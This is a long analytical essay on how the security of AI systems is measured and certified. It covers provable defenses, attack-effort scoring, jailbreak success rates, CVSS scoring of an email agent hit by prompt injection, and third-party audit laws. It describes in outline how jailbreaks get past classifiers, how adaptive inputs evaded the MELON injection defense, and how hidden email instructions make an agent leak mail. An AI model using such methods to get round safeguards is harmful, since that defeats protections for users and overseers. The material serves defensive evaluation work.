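Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" changes very little text but may reverse the meaning, and an attacker can completely reword a harmful request without changing its meaning. Guarantees for language models therefore tend to cover one narrow way of altering a prompt.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) gives a simple example. Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by a string of odd text. The paper's program removes words from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a chosen limit, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the program blocks the prompt. When the added text is within the limit, one of the versions is the harmful request alone, so if the filter catches that request, the program will block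 it whatever text is added.

The proof is sound, but attackers can use methods it doesn't cover. One attack that beat RPO presented a harmful request as research for a spy thriller. Trimming that prompt would never turn it back into a plain request that the filter was known to catch.

MELON is a more troubling case, because its paper has "provable defense" in the title. It runs an agent once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent tries the same action both times, MELON flags the action as coming from a hidden instruction. This works only when a hidden instruction has the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search found inputs that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and it succeeded 76% of the time even without information about how MELON works. Buyers of a "provable" defense should ask what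 the proof assumes about the attacker.

Proofs about the ordinary software around a model look more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the user's rules before it sends anything. A hidden instruction in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, and this guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting the instruction.

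Engineers could probably prove that a small program enforces such rules, including the earlier one that an email agent may send mail only to approved addresses. They still have to write the right rules, and an agent restricted by them can't do tasks where the next step depends on what an email says. CaMeL also doesn't stop a hostile message from making the second model write a false summary. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a faithful summary, so testers can only look for inputs that produce an unfaithful one.

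## Rating attacks by effort, success rate and severity

When nobody can prove that an attack is impossible, testers can still report how much work it takes, how often it succeeds and how much damage it does. Insurance laboratories have long rated physical security by effort, for example by certifying that a bank vault resists attack for ten minutes. *Assurance and Sustainability* points out that a modern angle grinder or a burning bar can open such a vault much faster. German laboratories have been willing to withdraw certificates when better tools make them misleading, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

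### Attack potential

The Common Criteria measure the effort an attack takes with a point score called *attack potential*. The scoring rules are in Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria's *Publications* lists the 2022 edition as current, although ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of the parallel international standard. Under the 2022 rules, an evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

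| Factor | What it measures | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this product's design | Public 0, shared under a confidentiality agreement 3, limited to certain teams at the developer 7, known to a few individuals 11 |
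| Window of opportunity | Access the attacker needs, in time or in samples of the product | Unlimited 0, under a day and ten samples 1, under a month and a hundred samples 4, more 10 |
| Equipment | Tools for finding or exploiting the weakness | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several kinds of custom-made 9 |

An attack doesn't count if it takes longer than the window allows. For example, if a bank changes a key every week, an attack that needs two weeks to recover the key is excluded.

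The total determines which grades of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria's scale for vulnerability analysis, the product can still meet.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Highest AVA_VAN grade the product can still meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

A product being evaluated for grade 5 fails if evaluators find a successful attack rated at 21 points, but it could still qualify for grade 4. One low-effort attack is enough to fail a product that resists every other attack well. Under the methodology, several weaknesses together may also deserve a lower rating than any of them alone, because one can make another easier to exploit.

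The factors can partly replace each other, since an expert or a better tool may save weeks of work. The vendor considers motivation earlier, when deciding which attackers the product has to withstand, and it receives no separate points. According to the methodology, its values "are not mathematically proven", and certification bodies may adjust them for particular technologies.

### Scoring a guessed PIN

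The methodology gives a worked example in which users log in at unguarded terminals with a four- to six-digit number. No digit may repeat, and sequences such as 3456 are forbidden. An evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit number. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without repeated digits, and removing the seven rising and seven falling sequences leaves 5,026.

The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours. The attack requires no special equipment or knowledge.

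The methodology gives this attack 1 point and rates it as too easy to count as Basic, but its own tables have no rating below Basic and give the attack a higher score. The attack takes more than a day, which is worth 1 point, and the example assumes "easy" access, which is worth another, for a total of 2. But easy access means less than a day at the terminal, so an attacker who needs 42 hours arguably belongs in the next access category, which would bring the total to 5.

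The official example can reasonably get 1, 2 or 5 points. The product fails every grade with any of these scores, because no grade allows a successful attack under 10 points. But careful evaluators will sometimes disagree about attacks near a threshold, where the difference could change the verdict.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The same scale gives odd results for AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any harmful request in a given field. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The testers took about ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past the newer model's.

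The scores below assume that the testers needed only public information, an ordinary account and an ordinary computer.

| Factor | Guessed PIN | Ten-minute jailbreak | Seven-hour jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The newer model took about forty times as long to break, but the two jailbreaks get the same score because an attack that takes less than a day earns no points for time. Both models would fail every grade. The scale suits chips that take weeks or months to attack, and it would need finer steps at the bottom to be much use for jailbreaks.

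Equipment is also a poor measure of the effort needed to attack an AI system. The methodology counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, but anyone with a credit card can now rent that much computing power. The number of queries and their price would be more informative for an automated attack on a model.

The score for knowledge of the target is based on the assumption that the developer has design secrets that would help an attacker, which is often true for a chip. An AI developer may also have useful secrets, such as the details of its filters, but it has no list of the inputs that will defeat the model, so attackers find those by trial and error. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, attackers can use far stronger methods, but the score for knowledge is still 0 because the parameters are public.

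The largest problem is that the methodology adds the effort of discovering an attack to the effort of carrying it out, although it expects discovery to produce a step-by-step script for repeating the attack on another copy of the product. According to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, smartcard evaluators score the two separately, as an *identification phase* and an *exploitation phase*. They also set higher thresholds, so a card needs 31 points to resist attackers with high potential, compared with 25 under the general rules.

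Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, its exploitation phase takes almost no effort. A layman copies some text into a chat window, which would score 0 on all five factors. An attack on a chip often remains hard to repeat, because each new card may need hours of laboratory work. But a developer that runs its own model can try to block a published jailbreak for all users on the same day, while a bank may have to replace millions of cards. A tester should therefore report the effort needed to find a jailbreak and the effort needed to repeat it as two separate numbers.

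### Success rates and repeated attempts

Most research on AI attacks reports an attack success rate rather than effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. Separate AI models, called classifiers, screen the user's messages and the model's answer, and can stop the answer partway through. In an automated test using kinds of jailbreak held back from training, 86% of attempts got through without the classifiers and under 5% with them. Adding the classifiers also made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and use 23.7% more computing.

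Five per cent is still a lot if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 5%, the attacker needs only 14 attempts for a better than even chance.

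A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the true success rate, p, is zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 attempts without a success, the rate could still be 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

By these two formulas, a developer must run about 58 × k attempts, and see every one fail, to be 95% confident that an attacker with k tries has at most a 5% chance of success. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, that is about 58,000 attempts. An automated test can reach this number, but a team of human experts usually can't.

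If attackers learn from failed attempts, their attempts are not independent. A failure may show them which words set off a filter, so the next attempt has a better chance. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% and each failure adds another 0.1 percentage points. The attacker then has about a 73% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, whereas the formula with a constant 0.1% gives 5%. The formula can also overestimate the attacker's chance. If a model refuses a certain request for a stable reason, sending the same request 500 times may never work.

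The 3/n limit has the same weakness because it covers only attacks like those tested. More attempts with the old, fixed attacks would not have revealed the danger from the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used.

The same average success rate can describe very different weaknesses, even when all the attempts are fair. A rate of 1% might mean that each harmful request gets through about once in a hundred tries, so an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get any of them answered. It might also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, in which case the defence does nothing to stop a criminal who wants that one answer.

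The rate also depends on what testers count as a success and as an attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests later versions of Anthropic's defence, counts an answer as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. An AI model grades the answers against a list of expected details. The paper counts queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, since others may have been using their free access for something else. This is sensible, but a different cut-off would change the number of attempts and therefore the rate. Two laboratories that use different definitions can honestly publish very different rates for the same system.

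### Hours of expert work

Sharma and colleagues measured effort in hours in their main test of human attackers. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that connects hackers with firms that want testing, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who took part tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, the best participant got six.

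The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, based on usage logs and their own reports, with a wide 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions, so its record doesn't necessarily apply to them.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged the answer. The classifiers had worked, so testing them alone would have missed the error in the surrounding software.

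The 3/n rule also works for hours if participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. Finding none in 4,720 hours is then compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 1,570 hours. This is rough, because a top expert's hour isn't equal to a beginner's, but it makes it less surprising that someone found a universal jailbreak after Anthropic opened a newer version to the public in February 2025. In that test, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them, including the one with the universal jailbreak, passed all eight levels.

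Attack potential is also difficult to rate when many people share the work. One person working full time would need more than two years to complete 4,720 hours, which earns the maximum of 19 points for elapsed time. Divided among 183 people, the same work takes about 26 hours each, which earns 1 point if they work normal days. The methodology was written for a single attacker or a small team, but thousands of people attack a popular chatbot and share their results online.

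The newer *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of human testing, in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions at a level comparable to an undefended model. Even if all that testing had gone into one version, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is weaker than the limit from the first challenge. The limit is weaker only because people spent less time attacking, so it doesn't suggest that the newer defence is worse.

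The UK AI Security Institute says in the report mentioned above that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the time needed to find them had grown for some models and types of request. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published by Institute researchers in February 2026, describes an automated attack that developed universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only information about whether the classifier flagged each attempt. Such automation seriously weakens any security claim based on hours of human work, because a program can make far more attempts than a person in the same time.

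The same attack triggers a great many flags while it searches. If the developer closes accounts with many flagged messages, the attacker needs a steady supply of new ones. This limits the attacker's access, so window of opportunity, which scored 0 for the jailbreaks above, would score higher. A report on such an attack should state the number of queries and flags as well as the hours it took.

### Severity and the CVSS

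The measures so far don't cover how severe a successful attack would be. For ordinary software, the usual measure of severity is the CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the standard and released version 4.0 in 2023, but version 3.1 is still common and is easier to calculate by hand.

Take the email agent from earlier sections, and suppose that a hidden instruction in an incoming message makes it forward private mail to a stranger. In version 3.1, the assessor first describes how hard the flaw is to exploit. The attacker can work over the internet (0.85), needs no unusual conditions (0.77), needs no account on the system (0.85) and needs no action by the user (0.85). The standard supplies these numbers and combines them:

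Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The assessor then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, that is, whether the attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable. Here confidentiality suffers badly (0.56) and the other two not at all, so

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

The unrounded sum is 7.48, which the standard rounds up to 7.5, or "high".

Another assessor might count the user's request to read the inbox as a user action, since the attack can't start without it. The last number in the exploitability formula then becomes 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5, or "medium". A third assessor might argue that the flaw is in the agent but the damage is to the mail server, a separate system, and that the attacker can also alter a little data. The standard uses a slightly different formula for damage that crosses into another system, and the score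 becomes 9.3, or "critical". Microsoft gave the same score in 2025 to EchoLeak, a similar flaw in its Copilot assistant. All three readings are defensible, and many organisations would use the score to decide whether to fix the flaw tonight or next month.

Assessors disagree about conventional flaws too. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently for several very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Most users surveyed knew about the system's problems but still considered it useful. CVSS does seem useful for sorting thousands of flaws into rough groups, but its scores aren't consistent enough to treat 7.5 and 6.9 as meaningfully different.

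Jailbreaks hardly fit the CVSS. When a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, nobody has read, changed or blocked any of the operator's data. An assessor who takes the definitions literally has to answer "none" for all three kinds of loss, which gives a score of 0. An assessor who treats the unwanted answer as a small loss of integrity gets 5.3 for a chatbot that is open to anyone, whether the answer is a recipe for nerve gas or a rude poem. Version 4.0 uses the same three kinds of loss in its base score.

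OWASP is adapting CVSS for AI in a project called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. An early version from 2025 lists ten features that can make a flaw in an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1, averages the total with the flaw's CVSS score, and adjusts the result according to whether attackers are known to be using the flaw.

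The list is useful because an agent that can make payments is more dangerous than one that only drafts text. Averaging is harder to defend, because it can lower the score for features that are meant to raise it. If the email agent scores 5 out of 10 on these features, for example, its 7.5 falls to 6.25 before the final adjustment. Assessors also have to make ten more judgements on which they could disagree.

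For jailbreaks, grading the answer directly would probably work better than using CVSS. Anthropic did this in its challenges by comparing the answer's detail with that of an unprotected model's answer. Someone must still decide how harmful the topic is, and that decision is better left to experts in chemistry or biology than to a general formula.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

A company with a hundred known flaws and time to fix ten needs severity ratings to choose among them, but severity alone can put the flaws in the wrong order. CVSS rates the complexity of an attack as either low or high, so a flaw that takes an expert a day to exploit can get the same "high" rating as one that takes a team six months. If both flaws expose the same data, the company should first fix the one that is easier to exploit. Attack potential would distinguish them because it measures the effort an attack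 requires.

For attacks on many people at once, the success rate matters most. If a criminal emails a hidden instruction to 100,000 users of the same agent and it works on one in a thousand, about 100 people lose private mail. The operator can use the rate to estimate losses and to check whether an update reduced them, provided it keeps the attacks and the definition of success the same.

The average success rate is much less useful for a universal jailbreak that reveals dangerous knowledge, because once someone posts a working method online, the thousands of failed attempts don't matter. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how long capable attackers took to find such a jailbreak, what access they had, and how quickly the developer could detect and block copies of it. Seven hours may be reassuring if the worry is a curious teenager, but it's a very low barrier for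 a group prepared to spend months making a weapon.

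## Who tests, who pays and who checks the tester

Success rates, hours of effort and severity scores are useful only if the testers tried hard and reported what they found. Most buyers can't check whether they did, for the same reason they can't judge the product's security themselves.

Suppose half of all email agents are well secured and worth $100 a year to an office, while the other half are badly secured and worth $40. Offices that can't tell them apart will pay at most about $70, the average. A good agent costs $80 to provide, so its maker loses money and leaves the market. Only the bad agents remain and the price falls to $40, although many offices would have paid $90 for a good one. Economists call this the *lemons problem*, after "lemon", American slang for a bad used car.

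A certificate can solve the problem if makers of good products can earn it much more easily than makers of bad ones. If a laboratory passes nearly everything, both kinds of maker buy the certificate, and the offices still can't tell good products from bad, but prices now include the cost of certification. Buyers also struggle to tell a strict laboratory from a lax one, so the lemons problem can reappear among the laboratories.

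### From government evaluators to paid laboratories

The Ware Report avoided this difficulty by having the buyer do the testing. It recommended that experts inspect a computer on behalf of the head of the agency responsible for running it. The Orange Book evaluations followed the same idea, so a careless evaluation would have hurt the buyer the evaluators worked for.

Under FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory instead. Murdoch and colleagues accept that the change had good economic reasons, and the Orange Book's long delays were surely among them. But they point out that a vendor will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. This can cause trouble even when the vendor is honest, because a company that sincerely believes in its product will see extra questions as a waste of time and money.

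Governments added three safeguards. They license the laboratories and can revoke a licence, a separate government body issues the certificate, and the schemes publish reports so outsiders can see what the evaluation covered.

These safeguards help, but the first, the threat of losing a licence, looks weak in practice. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. The threat may be enough to deter laboratories, but they also report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business as a result. Such complaints are self-serving, but they are what one would expect if vendors were shopping for an easy evaluation. A more basic problem is that the certifying body mostly sees what the laboratory wrote down, so it can notice a mistake in the report much more easily than an attack that the laboratory never tried.

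### PIN entry devices that were "evaluated"

A *PIN entry device* is the keypad a shop customer uses to type the secret number for a payment card. The Common Criteria profile for these devices required them to detect any added tapping device with high probability, or to respond automatically in a way that kept the PIN safe. A criminal who has the PIN and the card details can copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in older cash machines.

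Murdoch and colleagues found that several devices on the market failed to protect this information. One of them, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment at the back large enough to hide a tapping device. A criminal could push a paperclip through a small hole in the case to reach a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

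Vendors had advertised the i3300 and several similar devices as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The laboratory's name and the certification report should have been public, but the researchers could not find out the name and were refused the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the device without any government certification body taking part, under a scheme run by APACS, which represented the British banks. APACS called the approved devices "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Few shopkeepers would notice the difference, and some vendors claimed that their devices were certified.

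The scheme used the Common Criteria's name without most of its safeguards. Outsiders could not hold the laboratory to account because they did not know which one it was, and no certifier had to put its name to the result. A proper certification might still have missed the flaw, as the evaluation of the IBM 4758 missed the attack on its software. But the i3300's weakness was far cruder, and a published report would at least have shown whether anyone had looked for it. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, seemed to the researchers to have little interest in protecting the name.

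Bad evaluations often harmed people who hadn't chosen the device. When customers disputed a payment, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness with their PIN, or even of fraud. The banks asked courts to rely on the certification as evidence but frequently didn't disclose the report, so the customers' experts couldn't examine it. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that where other parties have to rely on a certificate, manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the laboratory or the level of certification.

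### Testing the payment industry's scanners

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory missed a flaw or ignored it. To get around this, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with known flaws and paid scanning companies to certify it.

Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands set up a council that writes security rules for everyone who handles card data. A merchant has to show its bank that it complies. Only large merchants need an auditor to visit, typically those with more than six million card transactions a year and some of those with more than one million. The others assess themselves with a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website remotely every quarter. The council approves scanning companies after they pay a fee and pass a test on the council's own site. In April 2019, 97 companies had its approval.

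The researchers' shop had 35 flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the council's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only the flaws that the scan required them to fix, and repeated this until the shop passed. They did this with six scanning services, four approved by the council and two unapproved. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system, so they share a row in the table.

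| Price per year | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Fixes demanded | Flaws left when the site passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 or $495 | Yes | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| About $236 | No | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| About $804 | No | 7 | 3 | 25 |

(Some fixes also removed a second flaw, so the last two columns usually add up to less than 29.)

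All six services certified a site with serious flaws. Even the best one certified it with seven remaining, all of which the rules required the shop to fix. Price was a poor guide to quality, since one company charged six times as much as another for a scan with the same results.

Some of these failures were probably unintentional. No scanner detected either of the two flaws in the login pages that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database. Each scanner sent the site between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and the pattern of requests showed that the scanners had looked for this type of flaw. Two specialised website scanners from the same companies also missed both flaws. One of two free website scanners found one of the flaws, and the other found neither.

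Other failures are harder to excuse. The researchers had left the shop's database open to connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines. All six services noticed this, but only two demanded a fix. The others listed it as a minor matter and passed the site. The body of the paper counts five of the six services as breaking the guidelines in this way, although its abstract gives six. The study can't show why they did so, but a service that fails a shop may lose that customer to a more lenient company, and shops that pass are unlikely to complain.

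Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure needs some caution because the most common such flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on program code loaded from elsewhere, and only one of the six services had tested for it. The researchers also assumed that the sites had passed a scan, since banks require one. The less debatable flaws were rarer but still worrying. For example, 14% of the sites allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, and 9% ran a remote-login program with known vulnerabilities.

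The paper doesn't name the scanning companies, because some of their contracts forbid customers from publishing comparisons. The lemons problem therefore persists. A shop that wants a thorough scan can't find out who sells one, so a company that invests in better detection gets little reward.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may test their models, and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation at the end of 2025. Most outside testers could only send queries to a model, as any customer can. Contracts were usually confidential, and developers didn't always reveal who had done the testing. Testers also depended on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism.

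The proposal defines an audit as a process in which a third party with access to confidential information rigorously checks a developer's claims about safety and security and compares the developer's practices with relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company instead of a single product, because an auditor can learn little from a well-protected public chatbot about a more powerful model that employees use internally. A thief who steals a model's parameters can also run the model without the public version's safeguards.

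The proposal has four *AI assurance levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
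| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Systems the company hasn't disclosed; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware inspections; unannounced visits | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million a year |

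At level 1, an auditor largely relies on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think anyone can carry out the top two levels yet.

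Like the Common Criteria's EALs, this scale measures only how deeply the auditor looked. The proposal treats the standard the company has to meet as a separate question, so a level 2 audit could establish very reliably that a company follows an undemanding policy.

The independence rules are stricter than those for security laboratories. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before doing work that involves their former employer. Audit firms should keep consulting work separate and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Payment must never depend on the audit's result, and from level 3 upward it must come from someone other than the audited company.

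Brundage and colleagues also want a body to check the auditors. Their model is the board Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from poor auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. This could reveal what the first auditor failed to look for, which is the hardest thing to see in a report.

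Several contributors work for organisations that would compete for this work, including METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models. These organisations have an interest in more demand for audits. The proposal is more credible because it would also place burdens on auditors, but its preference for private auditors over government ones is a reason for a little caution.

### What the new laws and schemes require

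Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that no other state had required such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the law closely follows those of California and New York in most other respects.

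Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

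The report must explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that a personal signature improves results. These requirements are useful, and could have helped customers disputing card payments in Britain.

The main weakness is that the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. A fixed fee prevents the auditor from earning more for a favourable report, but an auditor who wants the 2029 contract still has a reason to be lenient in 2028. The audit clause requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't create a licence that an incompetent auditor could lose or limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

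The audit is also narrower than it sounds. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, chiefly to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover subjects such as protecting unreleased models from theft, but the developer largely decides how strict it is. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework, as with the management systems discussed earlier.

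California is instead starting by certifying the testers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the governor approved that bill on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework in which a state agency sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of *independent verification organisations*. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify them, according to the article *California is deciding who may verify AI*. CIO Dive reports that on 9 September the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

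California will vet testing organisations, but no one will have to use them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors and doesn't vet those auditors in advance. A developer could hire a California-certified organisation for its Illinois audit if the organisation met the Illinois rules. It would make sense for Illinois to require this once enough certified organisations exist.

In the European Union, a *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The provider of an AI system normally chooses and pays the notified body, and the authority can suspend or withdraw the designation. The arrangement for security laboratories is similar, except that a notified body issues the certificate itself. The AI Act uses notified bodies mainly for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. For most of the other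 high-risk uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) hopes to become a notified body. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the three services it announced on 14 October 2026:

- For high-risk biometric systems, BSI follows the AI Act's procedure and reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. Until BSI is a notified body, this only helps a provider prepare for the official assessment.
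- For chatbots and similar applications, BSI tests the finished product for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language, among other things. The customer receives an evaluation.
- For other AI products, BSI assesses how well the developer manages risks, using guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC. Successful customers get a certificate and may use BSI's Mark of Trust.

None of these services is mainly a test of whether a capable attacker could break the system. An office that sees the Mark of Trust on an email agent might well assume the agent has passed such a test, much as shopkeepers could misread "Common Criteria evaluated". Biometric Update sensibly advises organisations to ask what is being assessed, against which requirements and by whom, and what the certificate will be recognised for. DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation from the Dutch authorities for the same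 biometric systems but hadn't announced designation as a notified body either. The rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027.

The table compares these arrangements. California's agency still has to settle many details, so some entries in the California row are guesses based on the scheme being voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | Access | What outsiders see | Who can remove a poor auditor |
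| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | The company at first; from level 3, someone else pays | Grows with the level | A summary, with the scope and level | A new oversight body |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | The audit clause names nobody |
| California SB 813 | Probably the developer | Depends on the state's rules | Depends on the state's rules | Probably the certifying agency |
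| EU notified bodies | The provider | Technical documents, quality management, sometimes models and data | Mainly the certificate | The national authority |
| BSI's voluntary services | The customer | The finished application or its risk records | Whatever the customer shows them | Mainly the market |

In nearly every row, the audited company picks its auditor. Changing only who pays would not fix this, because if all developers paid into a common fund but each still chose its own auditor, auditors would still compete to please developers. It would be better for a regulator to assign auditors from an approved list and bill the developer. The cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since a $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that the Illinois rule covers.

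Brundage and colleagues list a levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or business customers as alternatives, but don't choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have the best natural incentive to measure risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. But some have started to exclude AI harms from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay someone to measure it.

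### Too few testers

The best objection to strict independence rules is that there aren't enough qualified testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. There are many more conventional penetration testers, some formally accredited, but few have experience attacking AI models.

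Ordinary rules on auditor independence are hard to apply in such a small field. An audit firm whose only clients are frontier developers would need at least ten of them to keep each one to no more than 10% of its income, and there may not be ten willing to hire it. Many of the people who understand these systems best also own shares in the companies that built them. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their holdings and someone without a direct stake leads the audit. That seems a reasonable compromise for now, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement because the lead auditor might have to rely on the judgement of the people with shares.

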